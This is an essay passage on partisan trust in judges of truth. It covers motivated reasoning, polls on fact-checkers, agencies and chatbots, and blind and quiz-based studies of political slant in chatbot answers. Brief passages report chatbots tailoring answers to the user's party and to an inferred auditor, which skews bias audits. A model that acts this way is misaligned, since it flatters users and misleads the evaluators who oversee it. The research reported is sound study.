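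The ratings alone don't prove bias. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) describe a manager who has heard from a dozen co-workers that an employee is doing badly. A thirteenth says the employee is very capable. The manager had no prior reason to think this co-worker less reliable than the rest, but will reasonably conclude that he is a poor judge or happened to see the employee on an unusually good day. In the same way, someone with good grounds for believing in deterrence may think a contrary study probably contains a flaw. In the ordinary case, though, she should not come away more convinced of her original view.

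In Lord and colleagues' experiment, supporters of the death penalty said that reading both studies had made them more favourable to it, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said it had made them less favourable, by 1.7. But these were participants' own accounts of how they had changed. Gerber and Green point to later experiments by Miller and colleagues and by Munro and Ditto that measured opinions before and after the evidence and found no such polarisation, though one other death-penalty study did. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people received and found that beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence.

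The original experiment contains a hint of this. When opponents had seen only the result of the pro-deterrence study, they reported moving 0.7 points towards believing in deterrence. After they had also read its methods, some criticisms and the replies, the average reported change was 1.0 point the other way. The supporting material gave them something to argue with, and a published answer key could do the same for hostile readers.

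Taber and Lodge report more direct evidence of motivated reasoning in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. They gave people arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued against the unwelcome ones, accepted the welcome ones uncritically, and looked for sources likely to agree with them when they could choose what to read. Their attitudes became more extreme, especially if they already held strong views. Even this evidence may not be decisive, since Benoît and Dubra argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (2016) that people who evaluate evidence without bias can polarise too.

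The hardest findings for a purely Bayesian account concern perception. Bayes' rule describes how to update on evidence once one has it, but the two camps in the Beirut experiment came away from the same tape with different counts of favourable references to Israel. Simple motivated reasoning doesn't explain those counts either. Gerber and Green model it as a habit of shrinking bad news, so that a partisan sees a scandal in her own party as smaller than it is, whereas the Beirut viewers seem to have magnified the bad news. Vallone and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like an exception to the usual tendency to find support in mixed evidence. They trace both to the habit of accepting friendly evidence and finding fault with the rest, which leads people to think the facts are overwhelmingly on their side. That would explain why the two camps had different standards for fair coverage, but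 not why their counts differed.

### Whether partisans may check unwelcome verdicts harder

*Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (Kelly, 2008) distinguishes two ways of resisting evidence. A dogmatist reasons that since her view is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, and so dismisses it. Kelly thinks this is plainly unreasonable, partly because her final opinion would depend on which of two equally good witnesses she heard first. The readers in the worked example avoid this fault. If a reader had heard the welcome "false" before the unwelcome "true", her suspicion would have fallen from 20% to under 2% and then risen to 7%, the same final figure as in the original order.

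The other way is to examine the unwelcome evidence more closely and find a real flaw. Kelly argues that this is legitimate even if the person would never have looked had she liked the conclusion, because her motive for looking doesn't make the flaw less real. Scientists similarly scrutinize results that conflict with accepted theory more than results that fit it. A partisan has a good objection if she checks a hostile verdict and discovers that the answer key used an outdated figure, but not if she says only that the verdict is wrong and the key must therefore be biased.

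A partisan who checks a judge's verdicts unevenly still gets a distorted overall picture, because she will find the errors that hurt her side and miss those that help it. Kelly concludes that someone unaware of this habit can reasonably believe what her evidence supports, but that anyone who learns she has it should become less confident in the beliefs it has protected. A partisan who has listed a judge's errors against her side can test that list by spending as long looking for errors in her favour.

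In 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga asked how much weight to give the opinion of someone who disagrees with you. On his equal weight view, it should depend on how likely you would have thought, before working through the issue yourself, that the other person would be right if you disagreed. Suppose two friends judge close horse races and consider each other equally good at it. If one of them assumes after every disagreement that she is probably right, she will eventually feel sure that she is the better judge without having looked up any results, which Elga considers absurd.

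The reader who became 99% sure that her judge was slanted risks doing the same. She considered that the judge might be unreliable but never that her own estimates might be, and ten disputed verdicts alone do not show whether the judge or her estimates are at fault. She needs some independent reason to trust her estimates.

Elga is more lenient about politics. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann already thinks Beth is wrong on most of these questions, so she may reasonably expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth's skill at mathematics needn't change this, because they also disagree about how well such skill predicts good moral judgment. A rating company with an excellent record on coal coke faces the same difficulty when it turns to immigration, though on factual questions there is usually more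 common ground for assessing a judge. Kelly (2010) objects in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* that, on the equal weight view, it makes no difference who assessed the evidence correctly, and an irrational belief can become reasonable merely because someone holds it.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that partisans will think less of a judge who contradicts them, so finding this doesn't help us choose between the accounts. Both also predict the pattern that *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) calls well established, in which people rate experts by whether the experts' advice fits their own policy views. Gerber and Green propose a sharper test. Two people who are equally uncertain about a claim and find a source equally credible should respond equally to what it reports. If the one with more to lose changes their view less, motive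 is probably responsible.

They describe an experiment by Kunda that comes close to this. Kunda chose coffee drinkers and non-drinkers with roughly the same opinions about whether coffee harmed women's health, and gave them scientific evidence that it did. The women who drank coffee were less convinced. When Liberman and Chaiken ran a similar experiment, drinkers and non-drinkers both moved towards the evidence, and the non-drinkers moved further. But non-drinkers who read evidence against the health risk also became more convinced that the risk was real, which neither account would predict.

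Another approach is to change people's motives without changing their beliefs. In an experiment by Schuette and Fazio, also described by Gerber and Green, people rated research on the death penalty. Their attitudes strongly predicted their ratings, except among those who expected the researchers to compare their ratings with an expert panel's. If the ratings had followed only from prior beliefs, the prospect of a comparison should have made little difference. However, some participants may have started guessing what the experts would say.

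Outside the laboratory, Gerber and Green found a correlation of 0.77 between Democrats' and Republicans' year-to-year changes in approval of the president from 1953 to 1988. The two groups disagreed about the president at any given time, but good and bad news moved their approval in the same direction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans simply screen out unwelcome facts, although the data end long before the parties became as hostile to each other as they are now.

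For verdicts on AI, researchers could first ask people how likely it is that a given chatbot is accurate and that the rating company is slanted. They could then show each person a score that goes against their own camp, followed by one that goes against the other camp. Using Bayes' rule, they could predict from each person's initial estimates how that person's beliefs should change after each score. Someone who becomes suspicious of the company after the first score and largely loses that suspicion after the second is treating the scores as evidence. Someone whose suspicion rises as predicted but doesn't fall again, or whose view of the chatbot moves in the opposite direction from the first score, is probably protecting a conclusion.

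## Surveys of partisan trust in fact-checkers and chatbots

No one seems to have run that test, but pollsters have asked Americans simpler questions about judges they already know, mainly fact-checkers. In early 2019 the Pew Research Center asked whether fact-checking by news outlets and other organisations tends to deal fairly with all sides or to favour one side. 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers favour one side, compared with 47% of independents and 29% of Democrats (Walker and Gottfried 2019, *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*). Among independents, 65% of those who leaned towards the Democrats thought fact-checkers were fair, compared with 37% of those who leaned towards the Republicans.

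This distrust is one-sided, since 69% of Democrats thought fact-checkers were fair. A hostile media effect would have produced widespread complaints in both parties. Pew didn't ask which side respondents thought fact-checkers favoured. Republicans who saw favouritism presumably thought it helped Democrats, and some of the 29% of Democrats who saw it may have thought the same.

The result counts somewhat against the prediction that a judge who issues many verdicts will attract complaints from both sides. By 2019 American fact-checkers had been rating politicians' statements for more than a decade, and only one party had turned against them. Their verdicts may have gone against Republicans more often, or Republican voters may have heard more attacks on fact-checkers from their own leaders. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the complaint is correct.

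Pew's longer-running question about news organisations helps to date the gap. In 2019, 89% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats said that news organisations favour one side. This 32-point gap was about the same as in the two previous years Pew asked, and larger than at any other time in three decades except 2007. The modern divide over the press therefore seems to date from around the start of Donald Trump's first presidency, and the divide over fact-checkers may be equally recent. Pew does not appear to have repeated the fact-checker question, so the 70% figure is more than seven years old.

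In a poll from the summer of 2026, Republicans doubted media reporting much more than Democrats did, while most members of each party doubted the other's campaign messages. For AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 1,036 adults how often various kinds of statement are based on facts. Among Republicans, 45% said that media reporting rarely or never is, compared with 18% of Democrats. 73% of Democrats said this about the Republican Party's campaign messages, and 66% of Republicans said it about the Democratic Party's. Republicans rated the press between the two parties, as 32% said the same about their own party's messages. Democrats rated the press slightly better than their own party, whose messages 22% dismissed.

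### Support for fact-checking as a practice

Many Republicans who distrust fact-checkers still want someone to check facts. In January 2025, just after Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, the researchers David Rand and Cameron Martel polled nearly 1,000 Americans. They report the results in *We need content moderation*, an opinion piece in The Hill criticising Meta's decision. 83% of respondents, and 63% of Republicans, supported putting "false information" labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had judged false. When asked who should decide whether posts are false, 39% of respondents chose fact-checkers alone and 40% chose fact-checkers together with users. Only 8% of respondents, and 11% of Republicans, chose users alone.

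The two majority views among Republicans are compatible. If opinions had stayed the same since 2019, at least a third of Republicans (70% + 63% − 100%) would both think that fact-checkers favour one side and support labels based on their ratings. These Republicans may consider biased fact-checkers better than none. They may also be thinking of fake cures and doctored photographs, where political bias would matter less. Their position is close to perceived legitimacy, because they would accept labels based on fact-checkers' ratings without fully trusting those ratings.

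A Boston University poll of 1,003 adults in the same month found similar support. *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info* (2025) reports that 73% of Democrats, 62% of independents and 55% of Republicans found it acceptable for platforms to rely on independent fact-checkers to verify posts about public health. Only 48% of all respondents said the same of a system in which users write and rate notes. Most of the difference came from people who neither agreed nor disagreed (33% for the user system, 22% for fact-checkers) rather than from people who disagreed (19% and 16%).

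Both polls provide little evidence about partisans' trust in Community Notes, X's system in which users write notes on posts and X shows a note only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The Boston question mentioned users writing and rating notes, and Rand and Martel's survey included an option for users to check one another's posts, but neither mentioned that raters who usually disagree must find a note helpful. A partisan who dislikes the idea of strangers voting on the truth might think better of a system that requires agreement from her own side.

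Two months later, Horne and Craig (2025) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Despite Meta Ending Its Third-Party Fact-Checking Program, Most People Still Want Fact-Checkers*. Horne (2025) says the data suggest that Meta was not catering to its regular users, because people who got news from a platform at least a few times a week still wanted fact-checkers there. He also found clear differences between political camps.

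*Fact-Check the News You’re Getting, Question Major Media Reports, Americans Agree* (2026), from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, reports a Pew survey in which 94% of both Democrats and Republicans thought it important for people to do their own research on the accuracy of the news. People can hold that view without accepting anyone else's verdict.

### How the question changes the answer

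Majority support among Republicans in 2025 does not necessarily mean that they became more favourable to fact-checkers after 2019, because the pollsters asked about different things. Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020) describes another Pew survey, in which 73% of Democrats approved of social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading, while 71% of Republicans disapproved.

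| Source | Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and Gottfried | Do fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides? | 69% yes | 28% yes |
| Roll Call | Do you approve of social media companies labelling elected officials' posts? | 73% yes | at most 29% yes |
| Boston University | May platforms rely on independent fact-checkers for health posts? | 73% yes | 55% yes |
| The Hill | Should posts that independent fact-checkers judge false carry a label? | not given | 63% yes |

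Respondents probably pictured different people being corrected in 2020 and 2025. The 2020 question was about technology companies judging politicians, and the most prominent politician on social media then was a Republican president. The 2025 questions were about independent evaluators judging posts by anybody.

Support for fact-checking can also depend on whether a survey names the politician. Kim (2020) cites a survey in which support for fact-checking politicians in general differed from support for fact-checking Trump, depending on the respondent's politics. Rich, Milden and Wagner (2020), in *Research note*, also conclude that public support depends on who is asked and how. They found more support among people who were worried about catching COVID-19, who may have had more to lose from false health claims.

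A question's wording can also presuppose an answer to the disputed point. Rand and Martel's question described labels with links to "verifiably correct information", so respondents who took the description at face value had already accepted that the judge could tell true from false. The Boston pollsters asked people to agree or disagree with statements, a format that tends to attract agreement. Pew's 2019 question, by contrast, offered people an accusation of favouritism to endorse. None of these wordings is deceptive, but the differences make the Republican figures of 28% and 63% hard to compare.

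People also react to the name of the checker. *I don't trust them* (2024) examined organisations that might flag false posts and found that opinions of most of them, including the World Health Organization and CNN, varied with people's politics. Opinions of Poynter.org, a journalism institute's site, did not differ significantly by politics, possibly because few people had heard of it. YouGov (2026) asked 2,102 citizens about 48 news outlets and calculated each outlet's net trust, the percentage who call it trustworthy minus the percentage who call it untrustworthy. The parties were 85 points apart on CNN and equally far apart in the other direction on Fox News. Only ten outlets, including the Weather Channel and several business publications such as *Forbes* and the *Financial Times*, had positive net trust in both parties.

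A rating company known for testing AI systems on law and engineering might start with the same goodwill from both parties, but it might lose some of that goodwill after publishing a test on immigration. King, Phillips and Carley surveyed 1,010 American social media users about ten measures against misinformation in *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness*. They found that support depended on whether people thought a measure was fair, effective and unintrusive. People's opinions on all three can change once they have seen a rater's verdicts.

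### Trust and control of the government

If a government body issued verdicts on AI systems, people's trust in it might depend on who was president. AP-NORC has asked repeatedly since 2019 how much people trust federal agencies for information about the government. The table gives the share who trusted the agencies at least a moderate amount in the three most recent surveys.

| | 2020 (Trump) | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
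|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans went from trusting the agencies less than Democrats did to trusting them more, while independents hardly changed. One of AP-NORC's summary slides describes the partisan figures as "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust, but they also include people who trust the agencies only moderately. Without those people, trust rose only from 8% to 9% among Republicans and fell from 30% to 12% among Democrats. Trump's return thus moved many Republicans from distrust to moderate trust and drove away most of the agencies' firm supporters among Democrats.

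The president's party does not fully explain partisan trust in the agencies. Trump was also president in 2020, yet Democrats trusted the agencies more than Republicans did. Something else must have lowered Democrats' trust by 2026, possibly the agencies' own actions. New leadership can make an agency more or less reliable, and it is reasonable for people to change their opinion of the agency when that happens.

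Ipsos' *The shifting political landscape of what we trust* reports a similar reversal in who believes government officials' statements. In August 2020, 45% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats tended to believe them. Around the 2024 election, with a Democrat in office, 35% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats did.

The same thing has happened with AI regulation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively had fallen from 70% to 61% since 2024, while the share of Democrats who felt that way had risen by 20 points to 74%. After an election, a federally enforced honesty standard could lose one party's confidence and gain the other's, even if its answer key stayed the same.

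### Chatbots

Americans' trust in chatbots does not yet differ by party as much as their trust in the press. In October 2025, the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis asked 2,954 people how often they trusted political information from various sources. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin 2026) reports that 12% trusted AI chatbots most of the time or just about always, while more than half almost never did. The share who trusted chatbots was about one in ten in each party and among independents. By comparison, more than half of Democrats and about a quarter of Republicans trusted traditional media. In the previous week, 19% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans had used chatbots for political information.

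The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,585 voters in June, found that 57% had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. The news outlet also says that 39% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats and 28% of independents trust AI "a great deal". Those figures are implausible because they imply about 35% of voters overall, which leaves only about 8% for milder answers and no opinion. The article probably combined "a great deal" with a weaker favourable answer. Even so, Republicans and Democrats are only five points apart.

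In 2026, according to AP-NORC, 29% of adults had at least moderate trust in chatbots for information about the government, up from 18% in 2024, but only 7% trusted them a great deal or quite a bit.

These polls can't show how people would respond to a particular chatbot's answers. Many respondents have little relevant experience. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that estimates of how many have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. The project also found that ChatGPT's personalised answers lean slightly towards the user's own party, so Democrats and Republicans may have somewhat different answers in mind.

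A partisan gap is opening over the companies that make the chatbots. In the Pew survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, whereas Gottfried and colleagues report no meaningful difference two years earlier. In the pollster Harris's annual ranking of well-known companies by reputation, whose 2026 results Axios published in May, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. Anthropic's scores in the two parties differed by one point, even though it had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its technology. In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) again found Republicans more favourable to AI than Americans in general.

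Someone may dislike OpenAI's politics and still rely on ChatGPT for facts, but people may stop separating the company from its product during a political fight. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found that a short message calling ChatGPT biased against a person's party made the chatbot 28% less persuasive, which suggests that politicians could create a partisan gap in trust fairly quickly.

For now, a high truthfulness score would probably surprise many people in both parties. As with the unwelcome verdicts discussed earlier, they could reasonably become more suspicious of whoever issued it, and not necessarily for partisan reasons. If opinions of the companies continue to diverge, a high score for OpenAI could come to please one party and annoy the other, though one for Anthropic might not.

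AP-NORC asked people how likely they were to consider information factual if various bodies had verified it. 49% said "extremely" or "very" likely for scientists, 39% for an academic institution, 19% for federal agencies, 13% for a business and 9% for an AI bot or agent. The figure for federal agencies had been 29% two years earlier. The question was about information in general, but the answers suggest that people may not readily trust the usual truthfulness evaluation, in which a company publishes the score and an AI model does the grading. They might accept a university's verdict more readily, at least at first.

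### Evidence from other countries

Polls elsewhere also find broad support for fact-checking, but they provide less information about partisan differences. Turner reports a survey of more than 6,000 social media users in which 68% of Americans, 60% of Indians and 55% of Britons wanted platforms and media organisations to do more fact-checking. Logically Facts, a fact-checking business, commissioned the survey. The national totals could also hide a large partisan gap, as American totals often do.

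Carson et al. (2023) showed 8,235 people in Australia a fact-check of a false story about how Scott Morrison, then prime minister, had responded to flood victims, and varied which organisation had done the checking. Trust in the fact-check was high overall, yet about a third of participants said they would probably engage with the false story despite trusting the fact-check. High trust in those who issue verdicts may therefore affect behaviour less than their supporters hope.

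In Britain, public impressions of chatbots vary widely by brand. YouGov tracks impressions of AI brands on a scale where negative scores mean that bad impressions outnumber good ones. Elon Musk's Grok scored −22.4, against an average of −1.2 for AI brands, and it also did worse on perceived quality. A survey question about "AI chatbots" in general doesn't capture these differences. It may also miss partisan differences if one party's supporters like Grok and the other's prefer a competitor.

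### Loyalty and sincerity

Some partisans may answer survey questions to show support for their party rather than to report what they believe. A Republican who says that fact-checkers favour one side might still look up a fact-check before forwarding a rumour. The reversal in trust in federal agencies would look much the same whether people had changed their minds about the agencies or were expressing their opinion of the president. Some voters also change party, so the Republicans of 2024 and those of 2026 are not exactly the same group.

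Other answers probably understate partisanship. Only 12% of adults told AP-NORC they were extremely or very likely to consider information factual because it came from someone they agreed with politically, and 49% said it was unimportant whether information they consider factual includes things they agree with. But in the experiment that put the names of CNN and Fox News on identical reports, people's politics affected how credible they found most of the stories. People may not notice this in themselves, or may not want to admit it.

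Questions with checkable answers and something at stake would help separate what partisans believe from what they say out of party loyalty. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) partly does this by using people's trust in news to measure motivated reasoning about matters with a known answer, such as the share of journalists with a party affiliation who are Republicans. For fact-checkers, a pollster could pay people for accurately predicting how many of ten ratings a panel drawn from both parties would overturn. A Republican who thinks the ratings are badly slanted should predict a high number, while one who says so only out of loyalty would have a reason to predict a lower one.

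These polls measured trust in fact-checkers or in chatbots. None measured whether people would believe a published truthfulness score for a whole AI system.

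## Blind ratings of political slant in chatbot answers

In 2025, the researchers Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed people real chatbot answers without revealing which model had written them. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The subjects included school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, quotes two of the questions: whether the United States should enact additional tariffs, and whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it was. In all, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments of the answers, 18 each.

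### From paired answers to a slant score

Participants compared two models' answers at a time. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the researchers asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then asked about the direction of the bias. They averaged the replies into a score for each model, with negative numbers for a slant towards Democrats. Suppose, for simplicity, that a judgment counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, 0 for none and +1 for a Republican slant. Then

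Slant score = share of judgments finding a Republican slant − share finding a Democratic slant

OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. With this coding, o3's score could mean that 17% of judgments found a Democratic slant and the rest found none, or that 40% found a Democratic slant and 23% a Republican one.

A score near zero is just as ambiguous. It could mean that hardly anyone saw a slant, or that Republicans thought the answers leaned left, Democrats thought they leaned right, and their ratings cancelled out. The second case would be a hostile media effect, which the overall average would not show. The results by party therefore matter more than the ranking for the question of partisan acceptance.

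### Results by model, topic and party

On average, participants saw a left-leaning slant in o3's answers on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. For the Gemini model, they saw a left-leaning slant on six topics, a right-leaning slant on three and none on 21. When the researchers combined each company's models, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's had the second strongest, although the company's founder, Elon Musk, promotes them as unbiased. The average perceived slant of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek was statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

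On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republican and Democratic participants thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Harrison reports that Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

The researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025, and Hall describes the results in *AI's Political Architecture*. Grok, xAI's chatbot, now had the most left-leaning score, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable lean. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of the five models, but Democrats also saw left-wing slant in three of them.

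### How far the parties agree

Democrats mostly said that the answers favoured their own side, whereas under a hostile media effect they would have said that the answers leaned right. The two parties therefore mostly agreed on the direction of the slant. The Democrats' concession is better evidence of slant than a complaint would be, because they had no obvious partisan motive to make it. The 2019 poll on fact-checkers, by contrast, found distrust mainly among Republicans.

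The parties agreed only in part, though. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, which fits a relative hostile media effect. For the two models in which Democrats saw no left-wing slant, the pattern is closer to one-sided distrust. The difference between the parties need not come from hostility. A Republican and a Democrat who read an answer the same way will still score it differently if the Republican puts the neutral point further to the right, much as the two camps in the Beirut study seem to have held the news to different standards. There is no objective way to settle which neutral point is right because, as Hall says, contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer to measure against.

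Participants knew they were reading an AI's answers, though not which model's, so the two parties may also have agreed because both had heard that AI is "woke". The ratings of answers on the death penalty count against this explanation. Participants thought the answer from Alibaba's model, which called for abolition and didn't mention victims' families, leaned left. They thought Amazon's leaned fairly far right and Google's, which set out strong arguments for both sides, was neutral. If they had been rating AI's general reputation, the three answers should have received similar scores.

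### What the missing names would change

Many people would presumably expect a chatbot owned by Musk to lean right, so Grok's position near the left end of the ranking suggests that hiding the names worked. Hiding them also removed the names' influence on ratings, which matters outside an experiment. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that when researchers named ChatGPT and said nothing about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it biased against their party. Labels can influence ratings even when politics isn't involved. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people read web pages that sometimes overstated or understated what language models could do, then work with the models. The descriptions still affected people's ratings afterwards.

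The blind ratings measure how partisans judge answers without knowing which system wrote them, whereas a public verdict on an AI system has to name the system. The resulting ranking is a verdict on whole systems, but nobody asked the participants who helped produce it whether they accepted it. A Republican who admires Musk might rate unlabeled answers from Grok as left-leaning and still dismiss a headline calling Grok the most left-wing chatbot in America.

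### Instructions to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers, which used more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Participants found these answers less slanted and higher in quality, and trusted them more. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, perceived slant fell particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

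This is roughly what one would expect under an agreed slant, since a single correction can then satisfy both sides. In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that people judged unslanted much higher in quality, even compared with answers that favoured their own party. The ratings are weaker evidence than the experiment, since someone who dislikes an answer may call it slanted for that reason. They also conflict with the claim in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. People may want balance when comparing anonymous answers but something else from a chatbot they consult every day.

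A neutral answer can also be a bad one. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Hall uses the case to argue that a model must distinguish questions where it should balance opposing views from those where it should state what the evidence shows. A truthfulness evaluation would normally give no credit to an answer that presents two sides of a settled question, even if both parties thought the answer was fair.

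The researchers don't believe that participants were treating objective information as partisan. They say that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve, and that members of both parties and independents saw slant on many of them. The second reason is more persuasive, because a Republican refusal to accept facts would not explain why Democrats saw the same lean. The first reason applies better to the death penalty than to tariffs, because much of the argument over tariffs is about what happens to prices and jobs.

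Hall and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear. He thinks people may see even a tone of "I'll just tell you facts" as biased. If so, the agreement between the parties might not extend to an answer key.

### Tests that leave out the public

Researchers at the Brookings Institution counted a chatbot as politically biased if its stated preferences fell to one side on political quizzes designed for people. They gave 2025 versions of seven chatbots the 62-question Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. They asked every question three times and used the most common reply, repeating the instruction up to five times if a chatbot refused to choose an answer. ChatGPT and most other mainstream chatbots came out on the left, while Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. Grok had moved to the right on the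 Political Compass Test since earlier testing, but it came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz.

Brookings acknowledges that the quizzes oversimplify political beliefs and don't capture long conversations. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) also argue, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, that models adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking, so a quiz result partly reflects the model's guess about the tester.

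The Washington Post instead counted one-sided arguments. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) gave each model the Westwood study's questions, told it to answer in no more than 30 words, and classified each answer by whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its answers were wholly left-leaning than right-leaning. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products this way.

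*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports Anthropic's objection with numbers. Its author repeated the test, removing the Post's conditions one at a time. The last step also dropped "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and kept only those on which at least 30% of each party holds the position assigned to that party.

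| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The 30-word limit had an obvious effect, since it left little room for a second side. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title may also have mattered, perhaps because essays usually argue for something, but this result was within the margin of error. Answers that present both sides can still favor one. Under the author's stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed some preference for the left-leaning side, compared with 29.5% of Claude's.

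This criticism also applies to the blind ratings, because Schaul says the original study used the same instructions with a longer word limit. Its participants may have read more one-sided answers than ordinary users get, in which case the study overstates the slant in everyday use. The criticism casts less doubt on the agreement between the parties, since Democrats and Republicans judged texts produced in the same way. The public ratings also handle fringe questions better than the Post's method does. Under that method, a reporter has to assign conquest to the right, whereas a Republican participant who opposes conquest can rate an answer rejecting it as unbiased.

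In May 2026, Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, tested them for both factual accuracy and political slant with more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and that Grok's mostly leaned right. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Factual errors can also be slanted. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a comparison of childcare costs in which three chatbots made mistakes that all exaggerated how far the United States differs from other countries. Checking answers against a key could reveal this kind of slant, but not slant that comes only from which values an answer puts first.

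| Test | What counts as bias | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Readers see a lean | Close to neutral | Second most left-leaning, then the most |
| Brookings | Stated preferences fall to one side | Refused to answer | Shifted right on one quiz, left of centre on the other |
| Schaul | Arguments for only one side | Both sides in 93% of answers | More often left than right |
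| The Star on Forum AI | Biased answers about the news | Left | Mostly right |

Some of these differences may come from testing different versions of the models, but the method also matters. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, was the most conservative model on the Brookings quizzes, yet in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones. A partisan who wants to dismiss a verdict on a chatbot's politics can usually find another test that contradicts it.

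### The companies' own measures

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, in which AI models graded answers to political prompts. OpenAI used about 500 prompts and distinguished five kinds of bias. Brookings complains that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the work. Anthropic measured even-handedness. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic*, reports that the company compared six models, including competitors', and released its data so that others could check the results. Anthropic later reported even-handedness, the ability to present opposing views and refusal rates in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5.

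Hall calls both efforts serious but objects that each company used its own models as graders. A model with a political lean may not detect it, and Hall doubts that the public will trust a company's marks for its own product. His team also found that AI grades of slant often differ from Americans' perceptions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) measured such differences on 100 answers that AI graders had found especially hard to agree on. The average of three AI graders' scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of three human volunteers' scores. The AI graders usually got the direction of slant right, but there were only three volunteers, all from the researchers' own laboratory, so the comparison is weak evidence of how partisans would judge the same answers.

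### AI-rewritten and AI-summarised news

If a model can make its own answers seem fairer, it might do the same for other people's writing. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) tested this on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In the first experiment, 179 Republicans each read ten headlines chosen because conservatives had found them especially untrustworthy. A language model had replaced emotive words with milder ones in a random selection of these headlines. This made no difference to how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or to how willing readers were to consider the perspective presented.

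In the second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue, and conservatives' ratings rose on all three measures. Liberals did not react against the new versions. Strongly committed conservatives responded about as well as others, which suggests that even they were reacting partly to the text, not only to their idea of the press. But changing the frame can change what a headline claims, so conservatives may just have found the new claim less objectionable.

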